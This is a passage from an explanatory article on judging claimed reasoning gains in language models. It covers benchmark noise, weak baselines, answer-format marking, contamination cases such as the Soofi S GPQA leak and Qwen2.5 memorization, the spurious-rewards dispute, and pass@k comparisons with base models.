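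Xu and colleagues also ran VibeThinker-3B on a larger, more informative test, IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level problems. It scored 76.4, with a standard error of at most 2.1 points. Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.7, and chance can't explain a gap of 28 points. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 78.3, so the small model could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points behind it to 4 points ahead. Gemini 3 Pro trails VibeThinker-3B on AIME26 but leads it here by 6.7 points, more than chance would easily produce. The small model's tie with much larger models on AIME26 is weak evidence that they are equally good, because a 30-problem test would often show a tie between models that differ by several points.

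### Comparing models on the same questions

An evaluator can do better by comparing two models question by question. Hard problems tend to be hard for everyone. In one of the eight LeetCode contests, eight of the 14 models on the leaderboard had exactly 12 of 16 submissions accepted, as if the same problem had stopped them all. When two models share their difficulties, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between them. Miller gives the error of that difference as

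SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If each model has a standard error of 4.2 points, the error of the difference is 5.9 points when r is 0, 4.2 when r is 0.5 and 1.9 when r is 0.9. This needs both models' results on every question. Developers have those for their own base model and its trained successor, but usually not for a rival whose score they copied from a report.

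With one attempt per problem, the evaluator can use an even simpler paired test, which counts only the problems that exactly one model solved. If training made no difference, each of these problems is equally likely to favour either model. Six such problems would all favour the same model about 3% of the time, and five would about 6% of the time. On a 30-problem test, the trained model therefore has to solve at least six more problems, a gain of 20 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

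Miller also calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That figure is too high because the correlation assumed in the example would halve the variance instead of cutting it by a third, and the corrected figure is about 730. Under the same assumptions, a 30-question test can reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more.

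VibeThinker-1.5B scored 70 points higher than its base model on AIME25. Chance is not a serious explanation for a gain that large, but unequal testing could account for part of it.

### Which published gains survived a second test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores depend on details that reports often leave out. They ran nine models with 1.5B or 7B parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. These settings included the seed, which is the number that starts a model's random choices; temperature, which controls how random those choices are; and top-p, which restricts them to the more likely tokens.

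| What changed | How far scores moved |
|---|---|
| Seed | 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature | up to 15 points |
| Top-p | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points on AIME24 |
| Evaluation software | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |

Scores also fell when the researchers left out the chat format a model had learned in training or cut the number of tokens it could write. They recommend running a test as small as AIME at least ten times, with a different seed each time.

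They then re-tested published models under one set-up. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to the same starting point, R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Alibaba model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from its R1 model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested some of the same models with 32 attempts per problem. These are the scores on AIME24:

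| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | – | 28.7 | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The two re-tests agree to within about three points for each model. Open-RS3's published score is 18 points above the starting model's, but in the first re-test the gain was only one point. DeepScaleR still scored higher than the starting model when re-tested, including on AIME25, where it scored 30.3 against 22.3.

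Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for STILL-3, which seems slightly too strict for AIME24. As an illustration, they show that the new models' averages lie within the spread of the starting model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Counting only variation between runs, STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME24 is about 2.6 times its standard error. On AIME25, however, the gain was under two points and smaller than its standard error.

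Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 and Oat-Zero, one of the models trained from it, scored 79.4, but Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 82.9. Distillation produced some of the clearest gains. OpenThinker-7B scored 26.0 on AIME25 after distillation, compared with 7.3 for its starting model.

Re-testing can raise a score as well as lower it. Tu and colleagues measured a 1.5B Nvidia model at 6 points above its published score on one benchmark and 9 points below it on another. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored slightly higher on AIME24 when re-tested than its published result.

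### Weak baselines

A gain can also look too large because the "before" score is too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the published score for the starting model was well below official figures or independent measurements. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in someone else's tests.

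One of the seven was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. But they measured the untrained model at 49.4, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3. Swapping in the higher baseline changes the picture:

| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3 |
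|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| The expected answer format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because each figure is the difference between scores obtained under different set-ups. The set-up that lifted the untrained model to 64.3 might have lifted the trained ones too. To find out, someone would have to test both versions under the better set-up. Chandak and colleagues ask developers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that others can do this. Their evidence shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not that the true gains are zero.

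This model is unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's performance by 19.4%, more than any of the sensible prompts tried. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting one solved problem in the prompt raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4 without any training. A training method that raises the same model's score from 51 to 75 has therefore done no better than a well-chosen prompt.

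Researchers disagree about what makes a fair baseline. Tu and colleagues want both models to run under the same sampling settings, with the same number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues would tune temperature and top-p separately for each model, because a setting that suits one can handicap another. The second approach seems better for a claim about new capabilities, because such a claim is about what the base model could not do even under good conditions. But the evaluator has to put as much effort into tuning the base model as the trained one, and should tune both on problems outside the test.

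### The answer-format control

Answer format is a common reason for a low baseline. A marking program has to find the final answer in a page of reasoning, and in mathematics it usually looks for a typesetting command that many models learn to use to put a box around their answers. Suppose a base model solves 64 problems out of 100 but boxes only three quarters of its correct answers. A program that reads only boxed answers gives it a score of 48. If training only teaches the model to box every answer, its score rises to 64, although it can't solve any new problems.

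The control is to re-mark both models' existing outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the output. Lyu (2026) did this in *Same Answer, New Box* for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. When asked about a runner's average speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put B in a box. Both answers were correct, but a marking program that read only boxes accepted only the trained model's answer.

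Lyu measures the effect by comparing two gains from the same outputs:

format share = (gain under the original marking − gain under the tolerant marking) / gain under the original marking

Across four pairs of 7B models, marking programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. With the tolerant program the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent improvement came from a change of format. To check the tolerant program, Lyu also had other language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the correct answers or knowing which model had written them. Based on their readings, the share due to format was 77%. It was still 79% with prompts that explicitly required a boxed answer.

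Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32B pair trained with a different recipe. In ordinary mathematics tests, both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly all their readable answers, so programs that read only boxed answers introduced almost no error. Lyu also generated new outputs with new prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to the gains that the developers published. Still, the result shows that a reported improvement in subjects other than mathematics needs this check before anyone treats it as a transfer of reasoning skill.

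The study with one training example includes a similar check for mathematics. It used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The scores it gave were very close to those from the rule-based program and rose during training, so format alone can't explain the gain.

Another control is to train a second copy of the base model with rewards for format only. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, that copy gained 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 gained with rewards for correct answers. Its final score of 63.2 is close to the 64.3 that the untrained model reached in the independent test, which fits the idea that the untrained model scored lower on the first test mostly because its answers were in the wrong format. However, rewarding a format may also push the model towards a better way of reasoning, so re-marking the outputs is the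 cleaner test.

Answering more often can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions without a readable answer, while a distilled model of the same size left 76. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical, at 17.4% and 17.5%. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that leaves fewer questions unanswered can gain points even if its answers are no more accurate.

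### Borrowed scores, token limits and the best checkpoint

Xu and colleagues took rival models' scores from other sources, so the scores in their tables come from different prompts, sampling settings and marking programs. They marked VibeThinker-3B's mathematics answers with both a rule-based program and a language model, because rules alone can misjudge complicated answers. That is sensible, but a rival marked by rules alone may have lost points for correct answers in an unusual form. They did not use this combined marking for VibeThinker-1.5B, so even the comparison between their own two models is slightly uneven.

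Token limits can cause larger differences. A model that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. Xu and colleagues set no limit on VibeThinker-3B's answers beyond the model's own maximum. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey, some developers had allowed about 3,000 tokens on AIME24 and others 32,768. Raising the limit won't always help a base model, since some can't handle long texts and others would only ramble. An evaluator should therefore give each model as many tokens as it can use and report how many answers were cut off. If the base model still stops before the limit and fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

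Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can make the model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. If a developer picks that checkpoint and publishes the same score, the reported gain will be mostly luck, even if every test was fair.

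The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another. Xu and colleagues say they used "domain-specific probing sets" to choose VibeThinker-3B's checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, which meets this standard if those sets were separate from the benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several models trained by reinforcement learning improved on AIME24 but much less on AIME25. Repeated selection on AIME24 could partly explain the difference.

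## Had the model already seen the test?

Contamination is another possible reason why several models improved more on AIME24 than on AIME25. It occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them, which can let the model recall answers instead of reasoning through the problems.

The effect of leaked test questions on a claim about a new capability depends on when the model trained on them. If they were in the general training data, the base model trained on them too, so the leak may raise scores both before and after post-training. In that case, it creates a false gain only if post-training makes the leaked answers easier to retrieve. If the questions were among the post-training problems, the leak raises only the later score, and the whole gain could be false.

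### How questions leak

The simplest leak is an exact copy of test problems in the training data. General training data comes mostly from the web, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it includes GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. Removing all of these from trillions of words is very hard.

Test questions can also leak through paraphrases, translations and synthetic data. Developers often ask a strong model to write variations on existing problems. If one of the originals is a test question, its variations may keep the same method or even the same answer. The strong model may also have memorized test questions and reproduce them even when no one supplies them. Arena, a company that ranks language models, found a reworded test question in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 worked examples written by a GPT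 model.

Without VibeThinker-3B's training data, outsiders can't check whether any of the problem variations in it grew out of test questions.

### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It flags any training text that contains an n-gram from the test. Suppose a test question is "How many positive integers less than 100 are divisible by both 4 and 6?" With n set to 8, the search finds any exact copy, even in the middle of a long web page. But it misses a rewording such as "Count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are multiples of 4 and also of 6", which shares no run longer than two words with the original. A much smaller n would flag thousands of unrelated problems that contain phrases like "how many positive integers".

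Embedding search instead compares meanings, by turning each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Arena found that an embedding search did poorly on translated test questions. Its own tool, the LLM decontaminator, uses embeddings to shortlist the most similar training texts and then asks a language model whether each is the same question. The tool worked better in all of Arena's comparisons and found many reworded test questions in widely used training sets. But all these searches need the training data, which most developers keep private.

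A leak disclosed in July 2026 shows why that access matters. Soofi S is an open German-English model with 30B parameters, and it uses about 3B of them for each token. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) reported that they had trained Soofi S on reworded questions from GPQA, including the GPQA-Diamond set, in both English and machine-translated German.

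The team had meant to include paraphrases of the training questions that come with 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it gives its only set of questions the default label "train". The team's program chose sets by label, so it selected GPQA's test questions.

The collection of paraphrases made up only about 0.05% of the data for the last main stage of general training. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The developers were watching for sudden jumps and saw none. The 11-point rise looked normal because the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions. People outside the team discovered the problem by reading the published dataset.

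Nobody knows how much of the 11 points came from the leak, since Droste and colleagues don't report a training run without the leaked questions. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model, and released a corrected dataset. They also found that the same mistake had let three other tests into the training data, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

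For future training, they will check each dataset against a list of approved sets and search the final data for n-grams from their tests. The list addresses the cause of the mistake. The n-gram search is a weaker safeguard because it could easily have missed this leak, which consisted of paraphrases and translations.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

The best-known dispute about contamination in RLVR began in June 2025 with the *Spurious Rewards* experiment. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues gave every response a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. Chances of 0.1%, 30% and 70% led to similar gains at different speeds. A chance of zero left the score unchanged because the model had no rewards to learn from.

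To reward wrong answers, they took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it.

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with rewards for wrong answers. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly showed little change or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Since random rewards contain no information about mathematics, the gains had to come from something already in the Qwen models.

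Shao and colleagues thought this was a habit from general training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in its chain of thought and predicts the output without being able to run it. They call this code reasoning. Before RLVR, the model did it in about 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code reasoning more than 90% of the time. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of what RLVR does for these models is make them use code reasoning more.

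These figures also allow a rough check. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, the scores before and after would be

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 = 57.6

The first matches the model's measured starting score. The second is only 8 points higher, so the increase in code reasoning explains well under half of the 21.4-point gain. Even if the model used code every time, it would score only 60.9, about 10 points below its actual final score. The gain from rewarding format alone suggests that better formatting could explain much of the rest.

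Random rewards could strengthen a habit because the usual RLVR algorithm, GRPO, limits how far each update can go. RLVR makes the tokens in better-rewarded responses more likely and those in worse-rewarded responses less likely. Without the limit, these pushes should cancel out when the rewards are random. Typically, upward pushes stop counting once a token's probability has risen 20% above its old value, and downward pushes stop counting once it has fallen 20% below.

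Wu and colleagues give an example of how this clipping can favour tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and it can reach either one, so their effects roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some of the downward pushes on this token and none of the upward ones, so its probability tends to rise. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in a February 2026 revision they present this clipping bias as the explanation.

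### Completing half a question

Wu and colleagues suspected that the habit being strengthened was memory. They tested this by giving models the first part of a question and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often each model did so, in per cent, when it was given the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
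|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 questions but none of those from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, both of which came out after the model. This is very hard to explain without contamination. However, MinervaMath is also older than the model and shows almost no sign of contamination, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't determine whether it leaks into the training data.

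Llama is a useful control because some question endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each question, it completed 17.8% of those in MATH-500 and even 10% of those in AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This proves that the questions were familiar to Qwen, but not that it had memorized the answers, since a model that can reconstruct a question can then solve it in the ordinary way.

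A model can pass this test and still be contaminated. If it trained on paraphrases or translations, it is unlikely to reproduce the original wording. Soofi S might well pass on GPQA for this reason. Post-training may also make a model more likely to answer a question than to continue it, even if it has memorized the text.

The results also matter for VibeThinker-1.5B, because its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a smaller version of the most contaminated model in the table. Wu and colleagues didn't report completion rates for the 1.5B base model, but VibeThinker's MATH-500 score is still suspect. Its improvement on AIME25 is better evidence of a real gain, at least as far as leaks into the base model's training data are concerned.

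### RandomCalculation

If leaked questions explain the gains from random rewards, those gains should disappear on questions that can't have leaked. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that makes up arithmetic problems. It randomly combines whole numbers between 0 and 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They trained models on 700 of the five-step or ten-step problems and tested them on the other 300.

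Many of the answers are long decimals, so the models would almost never get one exactly right. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If the model's answer is a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + 0.000001), 1)

The second term penalizes the absolute error, and the third penalizes the relative error. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 199.9 scores about 0.95 and an answer of 190 scores about 0.48.

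With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, while rewarding bad answers quickly ruined performance. Random and wrong rewards did produce small gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, but these gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, and even then it never passed the best of its 16 original attempts.

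Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards worked on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination. They reject the alternative that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any training helps, because random rewards should then have worked on arithmetic too.

### What remains disputed

In both explanations, clipping strengthens whatever the model is already likely to write, which is a useful way of reasoning according to Shao and colleagues and a memorized answer according to Wu and colleagues.

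The *Spurious Rewards* experiment provides some evidence of memorization. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. We would expect this if the gains depended on leaked questions, although each test has only 30 problems.

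RandomCalculation is less decisive than it looks because it differs from MATH-500 in several ways besides being new. It has no word problems, allows little choice of method, and uses a different reward. Writing a program it can't run may help a model organize a word problem but do little for long arithmetic, so a gain from code reasoning could disappear even without contamination. Wu and colleagues also report that correct answers to MATH-500 typically had a high probability before training, while 0.5 was typical for the tokens in ten-step arithmetic. If the clipping account is right, we should expect little gain at 0.5 whether or not the questions had leaked, and high probabilities could come from a well-practised method as well as from memory.

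They also compared the model's responses before and after training, scoring shared wording from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on arithmetic. They took this as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized text. But the gap was about as large with correct rewards (0.56 against roughly 0.2), so much of it may come from differences between the two kinds of problem.

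*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. A real improvement would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this criterion assumes the point in dispute.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the contamination account most directly in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and Llama showed little sign of having memorized MATH-500. They also calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything, which would undermine both explanations. In their account, clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable but doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Their results conflict with Shao's and Wu's, which both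 showed Llama models staying the same or getting worse.

Part of the gain may instead come from the untrained model's score being too low, as Chandak and colleagues argued. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed the official chat format from the prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the versions trained with RLVR.

The survey *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A better experiment would be to train the model with random rewards and then test it on new word problems written to resemble MATH-500. Most of the gain should carry over to the new problems if it came from a way of reasoning, but it should disappear if it came from memory.

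The dispute matters less for judging a claim about new capabilities, because neither explanation involves random rewards teaching Qwen any mathematics. A developer who reports that training a Qwen2.5 model raised its MATH-500 score should at least show that random rewards don't produce a similar gain, and repeat the test on newer questions and another family of models.

### Newly written twins

In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI produced GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. The best models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K. Human writers matched the style and difficulty of the originals, so a model that could really solve such problems should have done about equally well on both sets.

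Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little difference. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more points. Contamination inflated some scores, but even the affected models could solve many problems they had never seen.

This method doesn't need access to the training data, and it can catch leaked paraphrases as well as exact copies. But it depends on the new questions being as hard as the originals. If they are slightly harder, every model will look contaminated, and if they are slightly easier, real contamination may not show. The new set can also leak once someone publishes it, and hiring people to write another is expensive.

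### Tests that are newer than the model

Mathematics competitions give evaluators free new questions every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) began running models on competition problems within hours or days of each competition. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. The public leaderboard put a warning on the score of any model released after the competition.

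They also used human results to check older competitions for contamination. Without contamination, a model's AIME 2024 score should place it at about the same rank among human contestants as its AIME 2025 score. Comparing ranks allows for differences in difficulty between years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 rank predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

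All the models were given the same 30 problems, so a shared excess of 10 points could mean that the 2024 test happened to suit language models better than people. This possibility can't explain why QwQ-Preview-32B stood out so far from the rest.

A new competition can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025. They say these were mostly easier problems that didn't affect the overall results. But a weak model may solve mostly easier problems, so its score could still be affected.

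A model could have seen any test published before the end of its training, including post-training. AIME26 took place in February 2026, about four months before the release of VibeThinker-3B, so MathArena would, under its rule, attach a warning to the model's score of 94.3. As an extra check, the developers used LeetCode contests from April and May, which had less time to leak into the training data.

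MathArena has since stopped using competitions because the best models had become too good at them and contamination was a concern (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The main replacement, ArXivMath, takes its questions from newly posted research papers. A language model reads the abstracts, rejects about 95% of the papers, and writes a question with a single answer from each suitable one that remains. It then checks that the question is new and doesn't give away its own answer, and a person reviews the result. Each edition costs about $100 in model use and takes one day of human work.

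The team normally releases a new edition every month and retires it from the active set after three months. The models can use software for calculations but have no internet access, so they can't look up the papers. Dekoninck and colleagues compare each model's results on editions from before and after the model's release and report that they are almost always very consistent, which suggests that little has leaked so far.

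### Practice on the same kind of problem

A model can't have copied the answers to a test that is newer than it is, but it may have trained heavily on very similar problems. AIME problems draw on a fairly narrow range of school mathematics, and decades of past papers are available. A model that has trained on thousands of these problems, along with variations written by a teacher model, may recognize the type of a new problem and apply a familiar method.

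*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) investigates this with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. The data contained many semantic duplicates, texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Training on such duplicates also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark that the model had not seen in any form. But it mostly didn't help on related benchmarks meant to test the same skill. The paper calls this shallow generalization. New questions from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal it, because the model does get better at those.

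MathArena's developers found a similar effect with their own questions. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-writing process on older papers to produce almost 6,000 training questions. They had a 35B model answer these and used the answers to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B. The small model then improved by 2.8 points on ArXivMath questions from April and May, and by 10.6 points on a second test that asked models to judge whether mathematical statements were true or false.

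The first gain, 2.8 points, is too small to mean much because it amounts to roughly two of the about 80 questions in two monthly editions. The second is more substantial, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at mathematics. At the time, the process created false statements by altering true ones from paper abstracts. A model that had seen thousands of examples could have learned what such alterations tend to look like.

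Whether this kind of practice undermines a claim depends on the claim. Students who work through past papers do get better at the exam, and good results on new contests would likewise support the claim that VibeThinker-3B is good at contest mathematics and programming. They would be much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a 671B model in general, because the larger model may have reached the same score with less practice on that kind of problem.

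## Could the base model solve the same problems if given more tries?

Even if a gain is larger than chance, remains when both models are tested the same way, and appears on questions neither model has seen, it may consist entirely of problems the base model could already solve sometimes. To check, evaluators give the base model many attempts at each problem and count how many problems it solves at least once. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, the gain is elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability the base model already had. Otherwise, the trained model may have acquired a new capability.

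### From one attempt to hundreds

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a test with one attempt per problem, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always seem unable to solve it. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If the success rate is 0.01%, the chance with 256 attempts is only 2.5%.

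Evaluators don't know p, so they make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Their estimate for the problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that include no correct attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and one is correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them miss the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%. Unlike the estimator, which is unbiased, this shortcut gives results that are too low on average.

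Evaluators then average the estimates over all problems. When k equals n, each problem scores either 1 or 0, so one success in 1,024 attempts counts as much as 1,024 successes.

### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on many pairs of models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied RLVR directly to base models. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which have high AIME scores, as well as models trained for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. Both models in each pair had the same prompt and sampling settings, and each mathematics attempt could run to 16,384 tokens.

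The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, by nearly 30 points for Oat-Zero and DAPO on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and picture problems.

They also followed one training run in detail. It started from Qwen2.5-7B and used 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others set aside for testing. These are the scores, in per cent:

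| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3 points over the same period and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the later gain in pass@1 was therefore limited to the training problems, and some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on a small set of problems.

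The first 150 training steps lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. Models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These margins are too small to show that RLVR expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they also don't fit the general claim that base models do better at large k.

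Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing their average scores. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, including all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text:

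perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | everything before it))

Yue and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems from both the base model and the trained model. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the base model's own most typical responses. The researchers concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

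Two problems are very little evidence for that. Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so it can hide a single unlikely step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never produce that token.

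Distillation gave a different result. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. This is a useful control because it shows that a post-trained model can keep its lead over its base model even at large k. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can add new ways of reasoning from a teacher, while the RLVR methods they tested mainly make the model succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve.

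A smaller experiment looked only at the problems that seemed new. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. For the "before" answers they had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives a single fixed answer. They then sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model:

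| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k, in per cent | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once and was right on nearly a quarter of single attempts, so the greedy answers had made the change look larger than it was. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, though, and the result may not hold for problems that the base model solves once in ten thousand attempts.

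### Right answers by luck

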